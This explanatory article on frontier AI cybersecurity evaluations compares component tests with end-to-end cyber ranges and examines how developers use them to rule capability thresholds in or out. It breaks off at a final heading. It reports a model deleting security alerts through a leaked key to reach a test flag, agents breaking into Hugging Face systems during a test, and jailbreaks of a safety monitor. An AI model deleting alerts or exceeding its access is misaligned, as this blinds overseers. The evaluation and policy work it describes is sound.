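# When frontier AI models pass the component tests and fail the whole task, or the reverse

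## What component tests and end-to-end tests measure

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their day. Before releasing one, a developer usually tests it for abilities that could help someone cause large-scale harm, such as by breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. Government institutes and specialist firms also run tests. Developers use the results to decide which requests the model should refuse, how closely to monitor its users, and whether to release it.

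A component test is a short, well-defined task that measures one skill needed for a harmful operation. An end-to-end test is a long task in which the model must carry out a whole simulated operation and reach its final objective. Between 2024 and 2026, the two kinds of test often supported different conclusions about the same model. Such a disagreement is called a discordant result.

Most of the cases come from cybersecurity, where specialists describe an attack as a kill chain, the sequence of steps an attacker has to complete. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, recommends that companies write out these chains and look for the steps where a model's help would matter most. A tester can then test a model on one step or on the entire chain.

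### Capture-the-flag challenges and cyber ranges

The usual component test in cybersecurity is the capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), a format that comes from hacking competitions. For example, a challenge might involve a small online shop running on a server, where a file holds a secret string called the flag. The shop's search box has a flaw that makes the server execute text of a certain form as a command. A player who finds the flaw uses it to print the file, then submits the flag. A script can check the answer immediately.

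OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document released with a coding model that February, also lists CTF challenges in reverse engineering (working out how a finished program behaves and where it is weak), attacks on running programs, and cryptography. For its harder levels, OpenAI accepts only challenges that need at least two exploitation steps in a row. Even then, the player knows from the start that a flaw exists and only has to find and use it.

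A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model can safely attempt a multi-step attack. The model receives an abstract objective and must make its own plan. In Printer Queue, one of OpenAI's scenarios, the model has to reach a machine where a failed print job has left sensitive information behind, then use that information to move to another machine.

Another of OpenAI's range scenarios, Binary Exploitation, requires reverse engineering, a skill that CTFs also test. In a CTF, the player is told to reverse engineer a program. In the range, the model must first notice that an internal server is running a modified program, then find a copy, reverse engineer it, and break into the server. Earlier models succeeded only when OpenAI supplied the memory addresses that the attack required, but GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded without them.

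Ranges can be much longer than this. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* tests an Anthropic model announced in April 2026. It includes results from The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and the institute estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it.

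The line between component tests and end-to-end tests is not sharp. In the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the testers divide another range into nine flags and score models on the first three separately, which turns part of a long operation into a series of shorter tests. In a biology example from the same report, models could retrieve the DNA sequences needed to design a plasmid, a circular piece of DNA used in genetic engineering, but struggled to produce a complete design, for example because they joined the sequences in the wrong order.

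Both formats are simpler than real attacks. A CTF leaves out the planning, deception and adaptation that a real campaign needs. OpenAI's ranges are less cluttered than networks in everyday use, and they lack the defences and monitoring of a hardened target, meaning a well-configured system with up-to-date software.

### Capability thresholds and rule-outs

Test results bear on a developer's decisions through capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability, defined in a developer's safety framework, that triggers stronger safeguards. Developers could instead set a limit on estimated risk, or on the computing power that went into training. The Frontier Model Forum found capability thresholds to be the most common kind in cybersecurity, because risk is hard to estimate reliably and computing power is a poor guide to danger. These are the thresholds that recur:

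- In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model is High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks that now limit the scale of cyber operations, either by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that would be of use in real operations.
- A model is Critical under the same framework if, without human intervention, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems, or if it can devise and execute novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone.
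- Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are tiers of safeguards that the company originally tied to levels of capability. Since version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company has used the term for protections already in place, and no longer specifies future safeguards as numbered levels.
- The critical capability levels in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) are points at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. An alert threshold comes earlier, and warns that a model may reach the critical level before its next full assessment. The cyber level concerns uplift, the improvement in what a person can do with a model's help compared with doing without it.

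OpenAI's two definitions each contain two conditions, and a model has to meet only one of them. Only one condition in each definition requires a whole operation. A model could in principle qualify as High by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities automatically, even if it never completes an attack from start to finish.

Testers rarely measure directly whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. They test related abilities and set a canary threshold, a score that indicates the model may have crossed the capability threshold but doesn't prove it. For its High threshold in cybersecurity, OpenAI uses three tests: professional-level capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, its cyber range, and CVE-Bench, a public set of real flaws in web applications. It treats strong results on all three as necessary but not sufficient for High.

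Falling short on any one of them therefore supports a rule-out, a finding that the evidence is enough to place a model below a capability threshold. GPT-5.2-Codex lacked the required consistency, and OpenAI judged it to be below High. GPT-5.3-Codex cleared all three canary thresholds. That removed OpenAI's earlier grounds for a rule-out but did not prove the model was High, and the company announced that it could not rule High out. OpenAI did rule out High for the same model in AI self-improvement, where the threshold is roughly the ability of a strong mid-career research engineer.

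"Cannot rule out" is thus a separate verdict from "has crossed", and a model can move from the first to the second. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, a model it had not yet released. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) cites, among other evidence, expert-led assessments in which the model built working exploit chains against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

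### Saturation and elicitation

A score can mislead because the test is too easy for the model. A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures the ability to build exploits from known vulnerabilities, so a stronger model could not have scored higher. OpenAI had already stopped reporting results on high-school and collegiate CTFs, partly because models had improved so much. End-to-end tests can also saturate. The AI Security Institute expects that ranges without defences will stop distinguishing between the most cyber-capable models.

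A score can also understate what a model can do if the tester doesn't draw out its best performance. Elicitation covers the tools, prompts, attempts and computing budget used to do this. Much of it lies in the scaffold, the software that lets a model run commands and keep track of a long task. When the AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving one model's scaffold, the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the text-processing budget that an unoptimised one needed.

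Anthropic's policy page (2026) includes an October 2024 admission that some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers, though the company thought the risk of substantial underestimation was low. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. A low score therefore needs more supporting evidence to rule out a capability than a high score needs to show one.

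### Four possible outcomes

Setting the two kinds of test side by side gives four combinations.

| | Whole operation passed | Whole operation failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Parts passed** | Agreement: the model has the skills and can combine them under test conditions | **Discordant:** the model has the tested skills but does not complete the operation |
| **Parts failed** | **Discordant:** the model completes the operation despite failing tests of its supposed parts | Agreement: neither test shows the capability |

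A model's place in the table depends on which end-to-end test one chooses. GPT-5.3-Codex cleared OpenAI's thresholds for CTFs and CVE-Bench but solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in CyScenarioBench, a test from the security firm Irregular, which puts it in the upper right cell. But it passed 12 of 15 scenarios (80%) on OpenAI's own cyber range, which would put it in the upper left.

A model could fall in the lower left cell, failing the component test but passing the whole task, if the operation can be completed without the skill that the test isolates. In OpenAI's HTTPS Oracle scenario, the model was meant to get a password by exploiting a faulty implementation of web encryption. GPT-5.3-Codex instead found the password in the traffic of a logging service that OpenAI had left exposed. After OpenAI closed that route, the model found the intended flaw too, so this was not a true case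 of failing the part and passing the whole, but it shows how one could happen.

### Average success and success at least once

Whether a model passes or fails also depends on how many attempts the tester allows. The AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps across all ten. One could fairly describe this as a first complete success, a 30% success rate, or an average of about two thirds of the steps completed.

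The usual choice lies between the average success rate and the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, which researchers write as pass@*k*. If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. It fails *k* independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If a model succeeds 10% of the time and gets 16 attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9^16, or about 19%, so the chance of at least one success is about 81%.

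OpenAI uses this sort of rule for its range, under which a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 trials. GPT-5.3-Codex's 80% pass rate is therefore the share of scenarios it solved at least once, and it may have failed most of its attempts at some of them. A fail is also inconclusive, because a model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would fail all 16 about 19% of the time. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed a scenario named Financial Capital, two GPT-5.2 models failed it, and GPT-5.3-Codex passed it again. These results may reflect real differences between the models or only luck.

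The formula applies to one task at a time. Suppose a model's average success rate over ten tasks is 10%. If it has a 10% chance on each task, it will solve about eight of them, on average, at least once in 16 attempts each. If it always solves one task and never solves the other nine, extra attempts won't increase the number it solves.

Scoring rules can create an apparent gap between performance on the parts and on the whole. OpenAI scores its professional CTFs by pass@12, so a model with a 10% chance of solving each puzzle on any one attempt would score about 72%. If the model also had a 10% chance of completing each range scenario, and a tester reported the plain average, it would score 10% on the range. The scores would differ widely even though the model was equally reliable at both.

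The appropriate measure depends on the kind of attacker. An attacker who can retry easily and unnoticed needs only one success, but one whose failures set off alarms needs the model to work on the first try or soon after. OpenAI reports single-attempt success for CVE-Bench, partly because defenders may detect an attacker who makes many attempts.

When a gap remains after these checks on scoring, there are four main ways to interpret it. The first is precautionary and treats strong component results as enough reason to add safeguards, even though the model has not completed the whole operation. The second treats the failure as proof that the model still lacks something the operation requires. The third is that the component tests may be so saturated that passing them is no longer evidence of danger. The fourth is that the end-to-end tasks may have required something different from what the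 capability thresholds describe, so failing them cannot show that the model is below those thresholds.

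## The case for treating a gap as a reason for safeguards

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold, but it applied the High safeguards because it could not rule the capability out, as it already did in biology. On the precautionary view, developers should respond to a gap between test results in the same way.

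### Three skills and the test for each

OpenAI derived its tests from past cyber incidents that caused severe harm. In every case it analysed, the attackers had needed to find advanced exploits that worked in real operations, carry an attack through to its goal, and work consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. OpenAI chose one test for each of these three skills.

| Skill | Test | Scoring | GPT-5.3-Codex against GPT-5.2-Codex |
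|---|---|---|---|
| Finding advanced exploits | Professional CTFs | At least one success in 12 attempts | No material change |
| Consistency | CVE-Bench | Average success on a single attempt | 90% against 87% |
| Automating a whole attack | Cyber range | At least one success in 16 attempts | 80% against 53% |

CVE-Bench is the only one of the three that measures reliability. The model gets a general description of its goal and has to probe a web application from outside, without seeing the source code. OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 challenges, three times each. OpenAI's experts consider the flaws fairly straightforward, so a low score would mean that the model often fails at tasks it is capable of doing.

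All three tests are easier than the operations they stand in for. The web flaws in CVE-Bench, for instance, are less useful to an attacker than flaws in an operating system. A model that fails the tests is unlikely to manage a real operation, but one that passes may still fail against a hardened network, so OpenAI treats strong results as necessary but not sufficient for High.

The list of skills comes from past attacks, which is a weakness. A model that runs cheaply in thousands of copies might cause severe harm by trying thousands of targets, even if it isn't consistent. In that case, a poor CVE-Bench score would be a bad reason to rule out High, and a cautious developer would rule it out less often than OpenAI did.

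### What GPT-5.3-Codex could and could not do

GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency seven weeks earlier. OpenAI argued in its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) that a pattern of even occasional mistakes is incompatible with large-scale operations. But the two models' CVE-Bench scores differ by only three percentage points, or about three runs out of 102 (34 challenges with three runs each). If the runs are independent, each score has a standard error of about three points, so the two models may have been equally consistent. The December rule-out therefore looks less secure than it did at the time.

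The range results show a clearer change, but the headline figures mix two sets of scenarios because OpenAI added four to the 11 it had used in December.

| Scenarios passed | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 older scenarios | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| 4 new scenarios | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| All 15 | 9 (60%) | 8 (53%) | 12 (80%) |

GPT-5.3-Codex passed only one more of the 11 older scenarios than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model from November 2025. In December, when the range had no other scenarios, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a pass rate of 82%, slightly above the 80% that GPT-5.3-Codex later achieved on the larger set. The rise from 53% to 80% is measured from GPT-5.3-Codex's immediate predecessor, which did worse on the range than the model before it.

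Two of the new successes required sustained work. No earlier model had passed Medium Command and Control, in which the model has to control a machine through an intermediary with an unreliable connection. The attack path is simple, but the model must keep checking which channels still work. In Firewall Evasion, OpenAI had expected models to search the internet for a flaw from 2025. GPT-5.3-Codex had no internet access but found the flaw by probing the service.

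GPT-5.3-Codex failed three scenarios. One of them, CA/DNS Hijacking, requires the model to forge a trusted certificate and redirect network traffic to steal a key. Another is Leaked Token, for which the system card's text and table give different earlier results. In the text, OpenAI names GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as the only previous model to have solved it, but the table lists a fail for that model and a pass for GPT-5.2-Codex. The table matches OpenAI's December card, in which GPT-5.2-Codex was the first to solve the scenario, by a route OpenAI had not intended. OpenAI then closed that route, so the version that GPT-5.3-Codex failed did not have the shortcut. Excluding Leaked Token, GPT-5.3-Codex passed all ten older scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex passed seven.

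In EDR Evasion, the third failure, the network has software that detects attacks and locks the model out after too many alerts. GPT-5.3-Codex reached the flag but had triggered so many alerts that it could not finish. It then found a key in a setup log that OpenAI had left exposed, used it to enter the system that stored the alerts, deleted them, and retrieved the flag. After OpenAI fixed the leak, the model tried similar tricks without success, and OpenAI recorded a fail. The same logging service had made the shortcut in HTTPS Oracle possible.

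A success that depends on a tester's mistake does not show the skill the scenario was meant to measure. But real networks have such mistakes too, and OpenAI called both shortcuts realistic. The fail in EDR Evasion therefore applies to a network whose owner had kept its keys out of the logs.

Irregular's test in the same system card gave a much less worrying result. In CyScenarioBench, a model has to plan a multi-stage attack, choose between routes, keep to constraints, and recover when the network is not in the expected state. GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of the scenarios, though it averaged 86% on Irregular's shorter network attack challenges and 72% on those in vulnerability research. GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI placed below High, had also completed none, so the test did not distinguish it from GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI treated as High. OpenAI reported the zero in a single sentence and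 did not explain why it was not enough to rule out High capability.

### Why an unproven capability can justify safeguards

There are several reasons not to rely on that zero. A model can meet the definition of High without completing an attack. Tests also have to stop at some point, and an attacker with patience and money could let the model run longer than most tests do. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tested GPT-5.3-Codex before release, saw it produce new findings after more than 50 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and tens of hours of analysis.

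Perhaps more important, CyScenarioBench requires the model to work alone, but an attacker can work with it. If a model can find exploits and move between machines but loses track of a long plan, a competent person can keep the plan and give the model one step at a time. OpenAI lists a related danger among the risks that remain after its safeguards: a user may split a complex campaign into many small requests, none of which looks dangerous. For such a model, the component tests could be a better guide than the end-to-end test to what a person can do with it.

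Safeguards also take time to build. OpenAI says those for GPT-5.3-Codex took months of work. In its framework, the company commits to starting on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even before it makes a formal determination. A developer that waited to start until a model completed a whole attack in testing would have to delay the release for months or release the model without protection.

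The last reason is the difference in cost between the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the model is High, *B* the harm that safeguards would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of the safeguards. The safeguards are worth having if

*pB* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*B*.

Safeguards that cost a hypothetical $500 million and would prevent $10 billion of harm are worth having if the probability of that harm is above 5%. OpenAI's framework concerns harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, so even a small chance that a model has High capability could justify safeguards.

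*C* is not negligible, though, and much of it falls on people who defend networks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, it warned that its safeguards might affect legitimate security work while it adjusted them. These included a monitor that checks conversations about cybersecurity for dangerous content. In a test on deliberately difficult examples, about three quarters of the model responses that the monitor flagged were false alarms. OpenAI accepted this to catch more of the dangerous responses, but noted that false alarms create more cases to review and can delay the detection of real attackers.

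OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has later figures that give a better idea of how much a precautionary label hinders defenders. They include results for GPT-5.6 Sol, another model that OpenAI treats as High. With standard safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 5% of a set of tasks that involved writing proof-of-concept exploits, which defenders use to check that a flaw is real. With the access that OpenAI gives to vetted defenders, it completed 90%. How much the label hinders defenders therefore depends heavily on how quickly they can get that access.

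*B* depends on whether the safeguards work. Testers spent 1,375 hours attacking the monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex and found six universal jailbreaks, techniques that get prohibited answers across all the test requests. The UK AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI still judged the risk acceptable, partly because it could detect and ban users who got past the monitor. Safeguards that delay an attacker can be worthwhile, but the case for them is weaker than if they stopped every attack.

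The precautionary argument also leaves open which safeguards the label requires. For large-scale internal use of a model that is High in cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework lists protections against misalignment, meaning harmful actions that the model takes without a user asking for them. Fortune (2026) reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI did not appear to have put these protections in place. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it had meant the requirement to apply only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

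OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this autonomy, but it said it also had no robust tests for it. It was monitoring internal use of the model, but did not consider that monitoring adequate for a formal safeguards report. OpenAI went without some autonomy safeguards because it had not observed the capability, even though it had added cybersecurity safeguards because it could not rule a capability out. A developer that applied the precautionary argument consistently would have treated both uncertainties the same way.

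### GPT-6 Astra: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

Six months later, OpenAI faced the same kind of uncertainty about a higher threshold. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, based on a few days of preliminary tests and the views of experts. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, so the label matters even before release. The 2025 framework went further, calling for development to halt until OpenAI had specified those safeguards.

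Before it had an answer, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, extended monitoring to every use in which the model acts as an agent, and planned tests with government agencies. Its *Safety overview* (2026) also lists encryption of the stored model and an alignment test required before internal use.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, estimates that monitoring took roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models it covered. Many workloads were still on hold. Uncertainty about Astra caused only part of this disruption. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks after a separate incident, not involving Astra, in which its agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test.

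On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI's framework distinguishes between automated tests and "deep dives", such as assessments by experts. The published case for treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High rests mainly on automated tests, but for Astra, OpenAI's experts also had the model work on real, widely used software in a laboratory.

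The experts supervised these attempts for safety and checked the results, but could not give Astra ideas or steer its research. According to OpenAI, Astra took 29 hours to build a chain of exploits that broke out of a browser's sandbox, the barrier that separates web pages from the rest of the computer. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the usual protections and asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. On a hardened operating system, Astra took less than 12 hours to find a new flaw and use it to gain full control from an ordinary user account.

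Automated tests added to the case, but OpenAI suspected that Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench came partly from memory. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different known flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a version of the test from 20 flaws that had become public after Astra's training data ended. Astra fully exploited 31.5% of them by OpenAI's measure. During the test, it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

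This evidence fits the part of the Critical definition that concerns new exploits for hardened systems. It doesn't include an attack on a whole organisation, but the definition doesn't require one. However, the definition refers to "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI described its experts' results for only one browser and one operating system. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* adds previously unknown flaws in a database system and a mobile device, but none of the attacks Irregular observed succeeded against a fully hardened target. OpenAI's conclusion is therefore still a judgement, but it has much stronger support than the label OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex.

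Astra is a good example for the precautionary side. If OpenAI had waited for the September evidence before acting, it would have spent most of August developing a Critical model under weaker controls. But it is only one example, and the same company both issued the warning and confirmed it.

### The objection that the label becomes uninformative

The main objection to this policy is that it may end up applying to every model. As models improve in general, each new one will exceed the canary thresholds. If a developer adds the label whenever it cannot rule out a capability, every leading model will get the label, and it will no longer help anyone tell which models are dangerous.

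OpenAI's case shows signs of this. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI was already planning in December 2025 as though each new model could reach High. When GPT-5.3-Codex came out, Fortune (2026) quoted a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling it the first model that "hits" High, while the company's announcement stressed the lack of definitive evidence that it did. People who saw only Altman's post would not have learned that the label was precautionary.

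The High label also covers models of very different strength. OpenAI treats both GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the smaller models in Astra's family, as High. On ExploitBench, Sol scored 81.7% and Luna 43.4%. On the newer version, which uses recent flaws, Sol's best result was 5.5% and Luna solved nothing.

A label based on the canary tests becomes less informative as weaker models get better at passing them. Suppose that a High model always passes, and that a model below High passes with probability *f*. A pass then multiplies the odds that a model is High by 1/*f*. If the probability that it is High was 20% before the tests, a pass raises it to 71% when one in ten models below High would pass, but only to 33% when half would. As *f* approaches 1, the developer learns almost nothing from a pass.

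But the label mainly serves to trigger safeguards, and 33% may be high enough for that. In the earlier example, safeguards were worth having at anything above 5%, so the developer would want them even at the original 20%, before running any test. The tests are useful because they let a developer leave the safeguards off when a model fails, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.2-Codex. Once every leading model passes, a developer who wants to avoid needless restrictions has to find harder tests.

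OpenAI has done this to some extent. By the time it assessed Astra, it had retired its CTFs and CVE-Bench because models had saturated them. The tests it used instead separate its models. Sandbox Bench is an internal set of 22 targets in which almost all the flaws were previously unknown. Astra succeeded on ten of them, while Sol and Luna succeeded on one each. OpenAI placed both smaller models below Critical, so it does not give every new model the highest available label.

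This answers the objection better for Critical than for High. With Astra, OpenAI treated "cannot rule out" as an open question, spent 25 days on it, and published an answer. OpenAI never published a comparable finding for GPT-5.3-Codex, and in September still described it only as the first model it had "treated as" High. The safeguards may still have been justified, but anyone who wants to know how dangerous the model was has to rely on the test results rather than the label.

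## The case that failing the whole task shows remaining inability

Developers can also find it reassuring when a model passes the component tests but fails the whole task. On this view, the harm described in capability thresholds comes from completed operations, so a model that fails to complete one in a fair test is still below the threshold, however well it does on the parts. Developers used versions of this argument to support several releases in 2025, and OpenAI relied on one again in July 2026 for its highest threshold, Critical.

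### The argument step by step

1. Severe harm requires a whole operation, such as breaking into a company's network and taking over its main systems.
2. A model that could carry out such an operation would probably succeed in a suitable test of one.
3. The model failed the test.
4. The model therefore probably cannot carry out the operation, and it is below the threshold.

Most of the disagreement is about step 2. Let *m* be the probability that a model above the threshold fails the test. A model below the threshold almost always fails, so a failure multiplies the odds that the tested model is above the threshold by about *m*.

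Suppose the model had a 20% probability of being above the threshold before the test. If *m* is 5%, a fail lowers that probability to about 1%. If *m* is 50%, it falls only to 11%, and if *m* is 90%, to 18%. In the earlier example, where safeguards were worth having at any probability above 5%, only the drop to 1% would justify leaving them off.

For *m* to be low, the test has to meet three conditions:

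- **The task is no harder than the threshold.** Otherwise, a model could be above the threshold and still fail. An easier task makes a fail more convincing. A model that can't move between two undefended machines is very unlikely to take over a defended network.
- **Elicitation is adequate.** The model needs tools, time and a scaffold about as good as a capable attacker would give it.
- **There are enough attempts.** If a model fails all *n* independent attempts, the highest success rate consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). This is 26% for 10 attempts, 17% for 16, and 1.5% for 200.

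Extra attempts only guard against bad luck. If the scaffold loses track of the plan after an hour, 200 attempts may all fail for the same reason.

Some evidence supports step 2. Test networks are usually simpler than real ones, which makes success easier. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports a similar observation from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In the areas it studies, METR found that benchmarks like its own tended to overestimate real-world capabilities, and it had not seen them significantly underestimate those capabilities. If that also holds in cybersecurity, a model that fails on a test network would usually fail on a real one too.

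### OpenAI's rule-outs in 2025

OpenAI introduced its cyber range with o3 in April 2025. The range had two scenarios then and five by August, when the company released GPT-5. According to Axios, GPT-5 scored 27% on capture-the-flag challenges. It also failed all four of the range scenarios for which OpenAI later published its results. One of these, Simple Privilege Escalation, requires only basic movement between machines with valid accounts and then gaining higher permissions.

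Failing such an easy task is strong evidence that GPT-5 could not automate an attack on a hardened network. The component score was consistent with this result, so there was no discrepancy to explain.

By November, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had scored 76% on capture-the-flag challenges, according to Axios. It also passed all four scenarios that GPT-5 had failed and two of four new ones. It made partial progress on the third new scenario, Leaked Token, and failed the fourth, Medium Command and Control. OpenAI attributed much of the improvement to compaction, which lets the model keep working after it fills its context window (the amount of text it can consider at once). The model could use up to ten windows in these tests.

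OpenAI still placed the model below High, but failure at whole operations was no longer the main reason. The model's capture-the-flag and CVE-Bench scores both fell short of OpenAI's thresholds for potentially High capability. OpenAI concluded that the model's CVE-Bench performance "does not meet the level of consistency needed for High cyber capability".

The model completed most of the simulated operations but fell short on the shorter tests, which is nearly the reverse of the usual mismatch. Ruling out High capability still fit OpenAI's three-test method, but it depended on the claim that a High model must perform consistently, rather than on any inability to complete an attack.

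Irregular also tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and came closer to the inability argument. The model averaged 37% on Irregular's network attack challenges, 41% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 43% on evading detection. It solved none of the six hard challenges. Irregular concluded that the model would give a moderately skilled attacker only limited help, and that the results did not suggest it could automate whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or enable people to find and exploit flaws useful in real operations.

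That conclusion covers both routes to High, but results that do not suggest a capability do not necessarily rule it out. The distinction matters here because it is uncertain how fully Irregular elicited the model's abilities. Irregular found the model about as capable as GPT-5 or slightly less so, while OpenAI's own capture-the-flag scores nearly tripled from GPT-5 to this model. Irregular had access to the compaction software but too little time to experiment with it extensively, and OpenAI acknowledged that fuller use could have produced better results.

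The two organisations used different challenges, so compaction may not explain the whole discrepancy. Still, a test that makes little use of a model's main improvement is a weak basis for ruling out a capability. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended against the High label, but it also recommended continued work to ensure that outside testers elicit enough of a model's capabilities.

A month later, Irregular tested GPT-5.2-Codex with automatic compaction, a very high reasoning setting, and up to 1,000 turns per challenge. OpenAI reported these results:

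| Irregular's test | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November | GPT-5.2-Codex, December |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack challenges | 37% | 79% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 41% | 80% |
| Evasion | 43% | 49% |
| CyScenarioBench (multi-stage attacks) | Not reported | None solved |

The December averages come only from medium and hard challenges, so the improvement may be larger than the table suggests. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the new model and how much from the better set-up.

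GPT-5.2-Codex's score of zero on CyScenarioBench is the best evidence from OpenAI's 2025 releases that failing the whole task shows remaining inability. The model succeeded in about four out of five attempts at the network and exploitation challenges, but it completed none of the multi-stage scenarios. It apparently still lacked some ability that the shorter tests did not measure.

OpenAI did not use the zero this way. It again based its rule-out on a lack of consistency, and it later treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High despite the same zero.

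The cost figures strengthen the earlier objection that an attacker can do the planning and give the model one step at a time. In Irregular's tests, each success by GPT-5.2-Codex cost an average of $5.90 in vulnerability research and exploitation, $17.90 in evasion, and $32.80 in network attacks, so help with many of the steps would be cheap. Supporters of the inability argument can reply that people with this planning skill are scarce, and that many of them could do much of the remaining work themselves. The model's score of zero on the whole task shows that it did not replace such a person, but doesn't measure how much it could help one.

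### Google's harder challenges and xAI's comparison with professionals

Google relied more directly on failure at whole attacks to rule out a capability. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes two sets of challenges, both developed with an outside partner. The older set has 50 challenges, 12 of them hard, and each tests a single bottleneck, such as writing an exploit for a known vulnerability. The newer set has 13 challenges that simulate full attacks. One might require a model to gather information, exploit a flaw, map the network, and then exploit a second flaw.

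| | Gemini 2.5 models | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Older hard challenges solved | 6 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Newer challenges solved from start to finish | Not reported | 0 of 13 |
| Alert threshold | Reached | Reached |
| Critical capability level | Not reached | Not reached |

Gemini 2.5 still failed many of the hard component tasks. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, also struggled with the toughest real-world scenarios. Gemini 3 Pro passed almost everything in the older set, so the assessment relied mostly on the newer one. Google concluded that preliminary results from the newer set "confirm that Gemini 3 Pro is still below the CCL", the critical capability level.

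Google made between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. The 13 new challenges therefore received at least 130 attempts in total. A model with a 5% chance of success on every attempt would fail all 130 about 0.1% of the time, so bad luck is unlikely to explain why none of the new challenges were solved.

A shared weakness in the set-up is harder to rule out. Google gave the model command-line tools, Python, web search and a scaffold that prompted it to plan and revise its plans. This is reasonable elicitation, but Google did not report results with a different scaffold or a larger budget. The result is also preliminary and the test is new, so "confirm" is a strong word to use.

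The condition on difficulty is also doubtful. Google's critical level concerns whether a model gives attackers enough uplift to cause additional severe harm, and in its own analysis, Google counts partial automation of key skills as one way to do that. A model could make an attack much cheaper without completing it alone, so the zero score is better evidence about autonomous attacks than about uplift.

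Google's method includes a safety margin for uncertainty, and when the evidence does not exclude a critical capability level (CCL), Google labels the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL". It did not apply that label to Gemini 3 Pro in cybersecurity. It ruled out the CCL but kept its cybersecurity mitigations in place as a precaution.

The same two findings recurred in February 2026. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policy documents, reports in its summary *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* that the model reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) similarly finds that AI is automating some components of AI research but not significantly accelerating the whole process.

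xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) compares the model with a person. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, described Grok 4's general cyber knowledge and exploitation skills as a significant step up from earlier models. But it cited third-party testing to conclude that the model's "end-to-end offensive cyber capabilities remain below the level of a human professional".

This comparison is easy to understand but incomplete. A model that is worse than a professional can still make an untrained attacker much more dangerous, and it can work at a scale that no single professional could match. Using xAI's finding to rule out severe harm would require showing that such harm takes a single autonomous attacker with at least a professional's ability.

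### GPT-5.6 Sol and the Critical threshold

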